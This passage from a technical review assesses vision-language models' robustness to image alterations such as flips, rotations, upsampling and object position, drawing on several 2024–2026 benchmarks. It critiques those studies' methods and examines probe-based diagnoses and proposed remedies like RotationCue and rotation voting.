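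Whether the alterations raise or lower scores depends on the task. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, they caused the model to give fewer wrong "yes" answers but miss more objects that were there. If most questions asked about absent objects, accuracy could rise even though the model was recognising less.

### Larger models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* concludes that robustness doesn't improve with size. In the clearest example, Gemma 3 (2025), accuracy rose from 47.0% in the 4-billion-parameter version to 53.0% in the 12-billion version, but the share of images for which at least one change altered the answer also rose, from 47.1% to 67.1%. For LLaVA-OneVision (2024), that share rose less, from 19.9% in the 0.5-billion version to 25.5% in the 7-billion version.

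These comparisons are weaker than they look. The affected images include some with printed text, which a larger model may follow more readily. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision was right only 33.0% of the time, so much of its stability came from repeating wrong answers. Under the study's probability-based scoring, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL (2025) also scored only 44.1%, compared with 61.7% for the 2-billion-parameter version, which is hard to believe as a measure of ability.

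However, in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, the larger of the two Qwen2.5-VL models was more stable. Saxena and colleagues found that larger models had slightly smaller average drops on MMBench in all three families they could compare, but their results on MMMU-Pro were mixed. Size alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a robust model.

### Upsampling and elastic distortion

Saxena and colleagues' VLM-RobustBench covers 49 types of change. Forty-two come in three strengths and seven are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The version published at ICML in 2026 tests 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini (2026), up from 11 models in the preprint. Both versions report a largest drop of 34 points. The table gives average drops in percentage points for nine open models in the preprint, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

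| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, strongest | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, mildest | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Upsampling enlarges the image, by a factor of six at the strongest setting. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to interpolation artefacts, but this is hard to accept because plain enlargement removes no information. Gemma 3's software also resizes images to 896 pixels, so an enlarged image should look much like the original when it reaches the encoder, yet Gemma lost 32.1 points.

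A loss that large would make more sense if the benchmark's software cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, because at a factor of six only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain. Anyone who reuses this setting should check the output images before drawing conclusions about resizing.

Elastic distortion bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. The mildest setting lowered the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models' scores by less than a point on average, and the strongest lowered them by about 25 points. Saxena and colleagues report no human scores, so it isn't clear how many of the most distorted images people could still answer questions about.

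Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points at its mildest setting but only 4.1 at its strongest, so testing only the strongest setting would have underestimated its effect. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered the nine models' scores by just 1.6 points.

Tilting an image was relatively harmless. Even at 30 degrees, rotation wasn't among the five most damaging changes on MMBench for any of the nine models. For Qwen3-VL-30B, rotation can't have lowered the score by more than 5.7 points.

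### Why the two benchmarks differ

The drops are smaller on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that its questions leave more room for answers based on language. Removing the images lowered the nine models' average accuracy from 88.2% to 41.5% on MMBench and from 36.0% to 24.1% on MMMU-Pro. The models therefore kept about two thirds of their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, compared with just under half on MMBench.

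Low accuracy also limits how far a score can fall, which is clearer from the changes in individual answers than from the net drops. On MMBench, a vertical flip turned 12.4% of answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 8.3% and 4.1%. The total share of answers that switched between right and wrong was therefore fairly similar, at 14.4% and 12.4%, but the net drop was more than twice as large on MMBench.

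A larger share of the initially correct answers was lost on MMMU-Pro, 23% compared with 14%. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which any change to the image could undo. The small net drop is therefore poor evidence that answers to expert questions are robust to visual variation.

### Flips and unfair questions

Flips make some text and layout questions unfair, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers and do not describe filtering out any questions. A vertical flip is a half turn followed by a left-right mirror, so it reverses text as well as turning objects upside down. In MMMU-Pro, which includes music and pharmacy questions, flipped sheet music may show different notes, and a mirrored drawing may represent a different molecule.

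The horizontal flip gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. A mirrored photograph of a cat looks as natural as the original, so mirroring is unlikely to stop a model from recognising the cat. Much of the 6.9-point drop on MMBench probably comes from mirrored text and from questions about left and right. The vertical flip lowered the score by another 3.4 points, which may be closer to the effect of seeing objects upside down. This comparison is approximate because the two flips spoil different layout questions.

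A fairer test would replace the vertical flip with a 180-degree rotation, which keeps text readable for anyone who tilts their head. The tester would still need to correct the answer key for questions about layout, and should report results for questions about text separately.

### Relations in turned photographs

Questions about relations need the same care. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) rotated photographs 90 degrees clockwise and asked models how the people and objects in them were related. They used three existing question sets, one of which, R-Bench, is unrelated to V²R-Bench. The table gives percentage accuracy on upright images, then on rotated ones.

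| Questions | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

Shin and colleagues kept the original answers, arguing that people mentally turn a picture upright and still infer the same relations. That is reasonable for "Is the man holding the umbrella?", but a clockwise quarter turn moves a cup from the left of a plate to above it, so the original answer no longer fits the picture as displayed. The prompt did not specify whether to use the upright or the displayed view.

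Claude's 30.5% on MMRel supports this concern. A model that guessed because it could no longer make out the picture would score about 50% on yes/no questions. A score so far below that suggests that Claude's answers systematically differed from the answer key, although Claude also did poorly on the upright images. The losses of four to seven points on Reefknot are more likely to be failures of recognition, but some of its questions may also depend on layout.

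Gemini lost 27 points on R-Bench, while GPT-5.1 lost less than two on the same questions and five open models from 2024 lost at most six. One of the open models, DeepSeek-Janus-7B, scored exactly 64.66% whether the images were upright, turned clockwise or turned counter-clockwise. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also score the same in all three orientations, so this result is weak evidence that the model is robust.

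On Reefknot, telling GPT-5.1 that the picture had been rotated hardly helped, but turning the picture back did. An automatic detector identified the orientation correctly for more than 99% of images, and after correction GPT-5.1 scored within half a point of its results on upright photographs. This remedy is useful, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse on rotated pictures, because turning a picture back makes the objects easier to recognise and also makes the original answers correct again.

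Shin and colleagues' results for noise contain what looks like a calculation error. The paper reports that blur, noise and similar changes lowered GPT-5.1's R-Bench score by 9 to 12 points. Those drops match a baseline of 89.8%, the model's upright score on MMRel, rather than its R-Bench score of 80.2%. Measured from 80.2%, three of the four changes made almost no difference and the fourth lowered the score by about two points.

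### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning can make a model more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in the image. Saxena and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) with its Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering. On unaltered MMMU-Pro images, the ordinary version scored 35.2% and the Thinking version 50.0%. Under the strongest upsampling, they scored about 26% and 27%, so almost all of the Thinking version's advantage disappeared.

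Across all 133 settings, the ordinary version lost an average of about half a point on MMMU-Pro, and the Thinking version lost 3.8 points. This does not show that the ordinary version is more robust, because the Thinking version started with much higher accuracy and was still well ahead on average. The Thinking version's extra correct answers may have depended on details that the changes damaged, or one misreading early in its reasoning may have led to errors in later steps. Grading the first factual statement in each chain of reasoning, as well as the final answer, would help to separate these explanations.

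### Coordinates and paths

Fan and colleagues tested two tasks in which general knowledge offers almost no help. In one, a model gives the coordinates of an object. In the other, it follows a line and gives the coordinates of six points in order. The table shows, in percent, their strictest score, for an exact match, and their most lenient one, which appears to be for single points.

| Model | Exact path | Single point |
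|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Vision (2024) | 6.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (2024) | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Compounding errors explain much of the gap for Phi-3-Vision. If it located each point correctly 70.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 12.5% of paths, twice its actual rate. Qwen2-VL did better than the 1.3% that independent errors would give, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain pictures.

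Accuracy was highest at the first point, fell along the line and recovered slightly at the last. The two ends may be easier because they are visible landmarks. To find the points between them, the model has to follow the line, and one wrong turn can make every later coordinate wrong. A tester can separate this effect from errors at individual steps by supplying the correct position at each step and asking only for the next one.

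Fan and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that models are sensitive to position and orientation because they can't perceive spatial properties accurately. The scores are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Molmo-7B-D was among the best models at naming objects and reading arrows but never produced an exact path, so a model can evidently recognise an object without being able to give its coordinates.

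Some failures may also come from the answer format. Models learn different conventions for coordinates, such as pixels or fractions of the image's width, and a correct location in the wrong units counts as an error. Phi-3.5-Vision's score for single points was less than a fifth of its predecessor's, which could reflect a change in how it writes coordinates. A test should state the units and origin, show an example, and report the average distance from the right point as well as exact matches. Asking the model to choose between marked points would remove the problem of units.

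### Robot control

A robot has to turn what it recognises into a series of movements, so visual errors can accumulate over a task. Many robot-control models are built on vision-language models, and Saxena and colleagues expect them to inherit the same weaknesses. But their benchmark contains no robot tasks, and a drop in MMBench score can't be used to calculate how often a robot would fail to grasp an object.

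Moving the camera changes several aspects of the object's appearance at once, and also changes how movements on the screen correspond to movements in the room. A tester who wants to isolate position should keep the camera still and move the object across the table, checking that the arm can reach every location, since a failure may otherwise be due to the arm rather than the model's vision.

The score should also record separately whether the robot selected the right object, reached the right place and finished the task. A robot may misjudge a cup's position, then look again and correct itself, or it may locate the cup perfectly and still drop it. Separate results would show which step the change in the image disrupted.

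## Finding the component at fault and testing a remedy

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of a model failed. To locate the failure, a tester can measure the same weakness in the features that leave the vision encoder, the visual tokens that leave the projector, the language model's last internal state and the written answer. The figures below, for arrows in the centre and the corner of an image, are invented.

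| Stage | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | 97% | 96% |
| Visual tokens | 95% | 94% |
| Language model's last state | 93% | 80% |
| Written answer | 75% | 62% |

This model has two separate faults. The first is the gap between centre and corner, which appears inside the language model. The second is an 18-point loss between the model's last state and its answer, which is the same at both positions. Researchers who disagree about which component is at fault have often measured different faults.

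### Linear probes before and after the projector

A linear probe measures the first three stages. The tester collects a model's internal features for many images with known answers, trains a simple classifier (the probe) on them, and tests it on images of other objects. If the probe can distinguish left-pointing arrows from right-pointing ones, the features contain information about direction.

Fan and colleagues probed seven models on both sides of the projector. The table gives results for four of them, in percent, alongside the complete models' arrow scores. Guessing would get 12.5% of the arrows right and, if all 90 classes are equally common, 1.1% of the objects.

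| Model | Arrows: before | Arrows: after | Arrows: model's answers | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 82.6 | 11.7 | 39.9–50.8 | 44.2 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | 91.2 | 20.7 | 19.0–21.8 | 40.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 100 | 98.6 | 40.0–51.0 | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 100 | 100 | 40.2–50.9 | 44.6 | 65.9 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the projector causes "irrecoverable" loss and is the main source of the models' weakness. For LLaVA-1.5 this can't be right if its arrow scores are. Its language model receives the image only through the projector, so it could not have read 40% of the arrows if their direction had gone. (In the paper's separate comparison of the middle and the surroundings, LLaVA-1.5 read only 15 to 18%, which would fit the probe much better. The paper doesn't reconcile the two.)

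Qwen2-VL's object scores show what a probe really measures. A projector $P$ can't add information about the image, so for a label $Y$ and encoder features $v$,

$$I(Y; P(v)) \le I(Y; v)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. Yet the probe's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 65.9%. The projector must have made existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. In other models it may have made the information harder to use without destroying it.

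The original LLaVA's projector is a single matrix $W$. If $W$ maps different features to different visual tokens, there is a matrix $W^+$ for which $W^+W$ is the identity. A probe with weights $a$ on the encoder's features then gives the same output as a probe with weights $aW^+$ on the visual tokens, because $(aW^+)(Wv) = av$. There is no such guarantee for the two-layer projector in LLaVA-1.5. Still, a fall from 83% to the level of guessing is a good reason to check the probe itself, by rescaling the features, training for longer and trying a small non-linear classifier.

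The results for Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 rule out the projector as the bottleneck for arrows in these two models. Almost perfect information about the arrows reached their language models, but the models still misread about half of the arrows or more. Comparing them with a trained probe isn't entirely fair, because the models received no practice on arrows, but that doesn't change the conclusion about the projector.

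The object probe is harder to interpret, because its 90 classes may require it to locate each object as well as name it.

### Position bias in the encoder

*From Bias to Balance* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study that moved photographs around a nine-cell grid, concludes from two tests that the encoder is not to blame for position bias.

In one test, each of 1,000 photographs was pasted into every cell of an otherwise white image. The cosine similarity between the visual features and the language model's embedding of the caption barely changed with position in any of the five models.

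This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues took the features after the projector, so the test covers two components at once. They used a single similarity score to summarise hundreds of visual tokens, and that summary is likely to stay the same when the same photograph moves around the same white background. It might not reflect the loss of a small detail, such as which way an arrow points. The test also left out the eight distractor photographs that make the real task hard.

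For the other test, they divided each composite into 400 regions, whitened one region at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. The regions that affected the output were in the matching photograph, wherever it was placed, so the models were using the right part of the image. But the test measured only the final output of the whole pipeline, with only 20 photographs per position, so it doesn't establish that the encoder represents every position equally well.

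Fan and colleagues found the opposite when they probed the encoder's features, which showed a position pattern similar to that of the complete models. They also gave examples in which the encoder's most likely labels and the language model's most likely words shifted together when an object shrank or its background changed. This is consistent with the language model inheriting the encoder's mistakes, though a few examples can't show how often that happens.

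They also plotted the features of one object in different orientations and positions, and found that the features changed substantially. This is not evidence of a fault, because the model could not detect which way an arrow points if its features did not change with orientation.

### How one-way attention could favour a position

If the encoder treats all positions equally, the bias must start later. The 2026 version of Zhu and colleagues' study blames one-way attention in the language model. A language model processes a sequence in which each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In simplified form, a layer computes for token $i$

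$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the content of token $j$ and the weights $a_{ij}$, which sum to one, set how much each token contributes.

In LLaVA-1.5, each of the 576 visual tokens can attend only to the visual tokens before it. In a 3 × 3 grid, a token in the top-left cell has 87.5 visual tokens before it on average, and one in the bottom-right cell has 487.5. The language model therefore represents the same cat differently in each cell, even if the encoder represented it identically. The question comes after the image and can attend to every visual token, but some of those tokens contain information from far more of the scene than others.

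The 2025 version attributed the bias to a different component, rotary position embedding. This method makes the interaction between two tokens depend on how far apart they are in the sequence, so some visual tokens are effectively closer to the question. The later results are evidence against the simple explanation that a token's influence fades with distance. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the resolution, which shortens the sequence, Qwen2.5-VL's bias grew at the positions farthest from the question.

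In LLaVA-1.5's grid, neighbouring cells in the same row are on average eight places apart in the sequence, while neighbouring cells in the same column are 192 apart. If sequence order were all that mattered, the row would matter much more than the column. Their accuracy figures can test this prediction. These are the averages for three models, in percent.

| Model | Top row | Bottom row | Left column | Right column |
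|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (2024) | 72.5 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 81.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

Gemma 3 shows the reverse of the prediction, with a six-point difference between the outer columns and none between the outer rows. LLaVA-NeXT does best at the top, and Qwen2.5-VL does slightly better at the bottom. One-way attention may well contribute, but it can't fully explain such different patterns. Either training must determine which positions a model favours, or another component must be involved.

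A more direct experiment would keep the encoder and projector unchanged and feed the same visual tokens to the language model in reverse order. If the best and worst rows swapped places, token order would be responsible for the difference between them. Overall accuracy would probably fall because the model never trained on tokens in that order, so the tester should compare accuracy across rows instead of relying on the average.

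### Whether the two accounts conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once information loss and position bias are treated as separate faults. Fan and colleagues measured the loss of arrow directions and object names at the projector, averaged over positions. A projector that damaged every position equally would lower accuracy without causing position bias. Zhu and colleagues could then be right that position bias starts in the language model, at least for their task of matching captions to photographs.

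Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the models with the highest similarity between images and captions, were also the most accurate and the least affected by position. This fits Fan and colleagues' view that poor alignment between images and language makes models fragile, but a pattern across five models is only weak evidence.

The two studies conflict about whether position affects the encoder, and object size could explain why. Fan and colleagues' targets can be as small as a twentieth of the frame's width, while each of Zhu and colleagues' photographs spans a third of it. An encoder may represent the gist of a large photograph equally well in every position but still lose the direction of a tiny arrow in some. To settle this, someone would have to run the same probes on one model, at each of the four stages, with small and large objects in all nine cells.

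### Giving the language model the scene as text

Describing the scene in words also isolates the language model, because it bypasses the encoder and projector. Fan and colleagues built square grids of text, from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 entries, with one animal name among asterisks or random words. They asked six language models to name the animal, give its coordinates or count it.

The models named the animal 85 to 100% of the time with what appears to be the asterisk background (the paper's table and appendix label the two backgrounds in opposite ways). Random words lowered accuracy by about two points for the two Qwen models, 15 for Llama 3 8B and 44 for DeepSeek-7B. So clutter can lower a language model's accuracy even when nothing has been lost in the image. No model gave more than 5.5% of the coordinates correctly.

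The coordinate result is less damning than it seems. Tokenisers often merge a run of asterisks into one token, so the model can't just count entries, whereas an LVLM receives its visual tokens at regular intervals. Finding the word "dog" is also much easier than recognising a dog. A closer text substitute for the image would label each cell, as in "row 3, column 4: arrow pointing left", and ask the same question that accompanied the image. If the model also fails on that, improving its vision won't help.

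Fan and colleagues also tried translating the visual tokens into words. For a visual token $h$ and a matrix $E$ that holds the vectors of all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary, they took the entries with the highest values of

$$\text{softmax}(hE^\top)$$

Only some of the resulting words were related to the picture, and they changed when the object varied. But a visual token doesn't have to resemble a word to be useful, since the language model was trained on such vectors and may process them well.

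### Changes behind an unchanged answer

An answer can stay the same while the model's internal state changes. *Same Answer, Different Representations* measures this change, which it calls drift, in the language model's final layer. Drift is the average distance between an image and its varied copy, divided by the average distance between unrelated images. For Qwen3-VL-2B (2025), drift was 4.1% for shifts, 4.8% for plain scaling, 8.8% for rotation and 77.7% for printed text that named an answer.

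So the model's internal state hardly changed when the picture was shifted, shrunk or tilted, and the paper's warning about hidden instability applies mainly to printed text. Even the 77.7% should be read with care, because it comes from states recorded while the model was writing a free answer, and the paper cautions that these also reflect differences in wording. In states recorded before the answer began, printed text still caused the most drift, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the state for the original image, compared with 0.99 for shifts. These averages also appear to include images on which the answer changed.

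Drift isn't a fault in itself, because a model that can say where a cat is must register that the cat has moved. A more useful warning sign is the margin between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up:

$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{chosen answer}) - \log P(\text{runner-up})$$

If a shift reduces the margin from 3 to 0.1, the model still gives the same answer, but another small change may alter it. The margin can be calculated for any model whose answer probabilities are available, without access to its internal features.

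The study also compared the model's answers with those it gave for a blank image. On POPE's questions about whether an object is present, the model nearly always said "no" to a blank image. When it had wrongly reported an object in a real image, varying that image pushed its answer towards "no" too. This suggests that the variations weakened the visual evidence and the model fell back on its default answer. None of these measurements identifies the faulty component, since the final layer reflects all the processing before it.

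### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Wang and colleagues come closer to locating a fault. They trained probes on three open models from 2025 using OR-Bench, a test of judging how far an object has turned between two pictures. They tested each probe only on objects absent from its training data and scored it from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

Probes of the encoder detected almost perfectly whether the object had turned, scoring about 98. They scored 28 to 30 on the rough size of the turn and 15 to 20 on the exact angle. With random labels, the score on rough size fell below zero, so the probes weren't just memorising.

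Wang and colleagues then probed the language model's last internal state, the vector from which the model produces its answer. On rough size, the probe beat the model's answer by 17 to 19 points for all three models. On the exact angle, it led by about one point or less. Since the probe and the model's output layer take the same vector as input, the vector evidently contained some information about rough size that the model did not use in its answer.

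The amount of unused information is modest. With three equally common options, a score of 30 means being right about 53% of the time, compared with 89% for people. A probe that detected only whether the two pictures were identical could score 16.7. The encoder's scores of 28 to 30 are well above that, but the weakest of the three probes of the last state scored 15.4, so that model may have no unused information about the size of the turn.

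### Putting the information back as text

Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a remedy called RotationCue. A small network takes the encoder's features for both pictures and predicts whether they show the same object, whether it has turned, and whether the turn is small, medium or large. RotationCue then adds these predictions to the prompt as text, without changing the LVLM.

RotationCue has the best evaluation of any remedy discussed here. A remedy should work on objects and variations absent from its training, beat a control with the same extra training or information, and leave the model's other abilities intact. RotationCue trained on two other collections of objects and used OR-Bench only for testing. The table shows average accuracy over OR-Bench's eight tasks, in percent.

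| Help given to the model | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Cue from a different example | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| Cue written by the model itself | 48.6 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| RotationCue | 58.0 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Correct cue | 65.3 | 63.6 | 59.6 |

The wrong cues lowered accuracy, so the gains come from the cue's content rather than the longer prompt. The last row also tests the language model. Even with correct information about the rotation, the models stayed at least 16 points below the human average of 81.8%, so better vision alone would not close the gap.

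Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on similar rotation data. The fine-tuned model reached only 51.2% on OR-Bench and lost 8.0, 4.5 and 5.2 points on three other tests of spatial understanding. RotationCue changed those three scores by −0.4 to +2.2 points and needed about 15 minutes of computing on one A100 chip, compared with roughly 42 hours for the fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that it handles only turns about the vertical axis, so a tester would need another such network for each further property.

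### Training on varied images

An obvious remedy for these weaknesses is to train on more varied pictures. Fan and colleagues trained a model on part of their benchmark and tested it on the rest, and they also added variations to a general set of training questions. The general set brought only limited improvement. Training on the spatial tasks made the model better at giving coordinates, but it still traced paths poorly and was no more robust to changes of position and orientation.

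They conclude that the weakness is "fundamentally rooted in architectural design choices rather than data limitations", but this doesn't follow from their trials. They suggest that the general set helped so little because of "insufficient data volume", which is a data limitation, and they acknowledge that they tested no changes to the architecture.

Comparing the models doesn't settle it either. Fan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL's projector loses nothing because its encoder trained together with the language model. But Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its training data and input resolution, and it answered no more of the arrow questions correctly. Molmo-7B-D (2024), which like LLaVA-1.5 connects a CLIP encoder to a language model, read 63 to 65% of the arrows, compared with 40 to 51%, so the basic pipeline doesn't explain the difference.

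To support the claim that the architecture is at fault, a researcher would need to train the model on increasing amounts of varied data, say 10,000, 100,000 and a million images, and plot its accuracy on held-out variations. If accuracy levelled off well below the human level while another design kept improving on the same images, the architecture would be a plausible cause.

Niu and colleagues provide part of such a curve. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) to tell how a picture had been turned, using 1,000 photographs from COCO, a different collection from RotBench's. Accuracy on upside-down pictures started at 0.05 and settled at about 0.8 after roughly 7,000 training examples. The architecture didn't change, so it can't have been what prevented the model from recognising upside-down pictures.

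With sideways pictures, however, accuracy at 90 degrees rose during training whenever accuracy at 270 degrees fell, and then the reverse happened. A model would behave this way if it had learned to recognise a sideways picture but not the direction of the turn, and its preferred answer kept changing. A tester who stopped training when accuracy at 90 degrees was high, and reported only that score, could have wrongly claimed that the training had worked.

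Niu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not represent the difference between the two directions well. The arrow probes make this explanation less plausible, since all seven encoders carried enough information to identify at least 83% of arrow directions. Arrows are simpler than photographs, though, so a probe trained to separate the 90-degree photographs from the 270-degree ones would be a more direct test.

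### Turning the image four ways

Niu and colleagues use rotation voting, which needs no training. They rotate each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, ask the model about each version separately, subtract the added rotation from each answer and take the most common result.

Suppose a photograph is at 270 degrees. The model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90" for every sideways one.

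| Added turn | Total turn | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

The vote is three to one for 270 degrees, which is correct, even though the model got the original picture wrong. If the model instead guessed the direction of each sideways picture at random, both guesses would be wrong a quarter of the time, and the vote would be tied in those cases. With ties broken at random, the method would be right 87.5% of the time.

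On RotBench's 50 harder photographs, voting raised GPT-4o's (2024) average accuracy over the four orientations from 0.65 to 0.85, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 0.43 to 0.54. Accuracy also became nearly equal across orientations, because the method shows the model the same four pictures whichever way the photograph starts.

Voting takes four requests per picture and assumes only four orientations are possible. Covering every 15 degrees would take 24 requests. For straightening photographs, a dedicated orientation detector like the one Shin and colleagues used takes less computation and is more accurate.

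Putting all four versions into one image worked less reliably. With instructions on how to use this grid, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) improved from 0.46 to 0.71 at 90 degrees and from 0.49 to 0.74 at 270, compared with step-by-step reasoning alone. The accuracy of o3 (2025) rose from 0.57 to 0.75 at 270 degrees but fell from 0.36 to 0.31 at 90. On the larger set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B became much worse even at recognising upright pictures. Captions, depth maps and object outlines did not consistently help the models that received them.

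A model that can crop, zoom or rotate a picture with a tool can carry out such procedures itself. Vohra and Xu found that cutting a photograph into tiles already helped several 2026 models with small details. A tester should therefore compare the tool with the same number of fixed crops or rotations. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the model benefited from choosing useful views or just from having more views.

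### Changing how the language model receives the image

Zhu and colleagues proposed a different remedy for each of their two explanations. In the 2025 version, they gave every visual token the same position number, so none was closer to the question than another. LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy on the nine-cell test rose from 65.0% to 96.4% without retraining, and the variance between cells fell from 54.9 to 0.02.

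Every correct answer in that test is "yes", so a model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would also appear completely cured. The other models' results give some reason for suspicion. Gemma 3's cells became more even as its average rose from 82% to 92%, while the averages of the two Qwen2.5-VL models stayed near 82% and their cells became slightly less even.

The 2026 version uses global context injection instead. The software computes a summary of all the visual tokens and mixes it into each one, so whichever token the language model relies on most also carries information about the rest of the image. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this doesn't reduce the information available for the answer. The proof is of limited reassurance because a model may not use the information available to it, as OR-Bench showed.

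The table gives their average accuracy on POPE, in percent.

| Model | Original | With global context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemma3n-E4B (2025) | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Of the five models, only Qwen3-VL improved by more than half a point. All five were also fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and no control had the same fine-tuning without the added context, so even Qwen3-VL's 2.5-point gain may come from the extra training. LLaVA-1.5, which was retrained from scratch, improved from 81.4% to 87.0%, but an earlier method that reorders the visual tokens reached 86.9%.

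POPE also doesn't move any objects, so these gains aren't evidence that a model has become less sensitive to position. A test of that needs new positions and object sizes, questions whose answer is sometimes "no", and questions about where the object is. The location questions matter because a remedy that made all positions look alike to the language model could help it identify a cat but prevent it from identifying which side the cat is on.

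### Larger models

Using a larger model is the simplest remedy to try, but the studies disagree about whether it works. Fan and colleagues argue that it does, based on two pairs of models, while Saxena and colleagues say that robustness does not depend on size. The table lists the main results from smallest to largest model, all from 2025 except Molmo2 (2026). Lower numbers are better.

| Study | Models | Measure | Results |
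|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 32B, 72B | Gap between best and worst cell, in points | 4.2, 1.6, 3.2 |
| Saxena and colleagues | InternVL3.5 4B, 8B, 14B | Share of visual gain lost on MMBench | 7.7%, 6.5%, 6.0% |
| Saxena and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B, 30B | Same | 3.9%, 5.2%, 3.5% |
| Saxena and colleagues | Molmo2 4B, 8B | Same | 5.5%, 4.4% |
| *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Qwen3-VL 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | Images with any changed answer | 37.6%, 47.6%, 39.7%, 54.7% |

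The last row is hard to compare with the others because it includes printed text that names an answer. This text changed 27.0% of the 4B model's answers but only 19.2% of the 2B model's. The 32B model's result is also doubtful because that model had low accuracy on the unaltered images.

The evidence slightly favours larger models, but the differences are small and don't always follow model size. On MMMU-Pro, for example, the 30B version of Qwen3-VL lost a larger share of its visual gain (12.1%) than the 8B version (4.7%).

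"Size" is also a loose description of what changed. Qwen3-VL-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, fewer than the 8B model uses. If two versions share a vision encoder and differ only in their language model, the larger one can't recover details the encoder has lost, so it could reduce only the errors that arise after the encoder.
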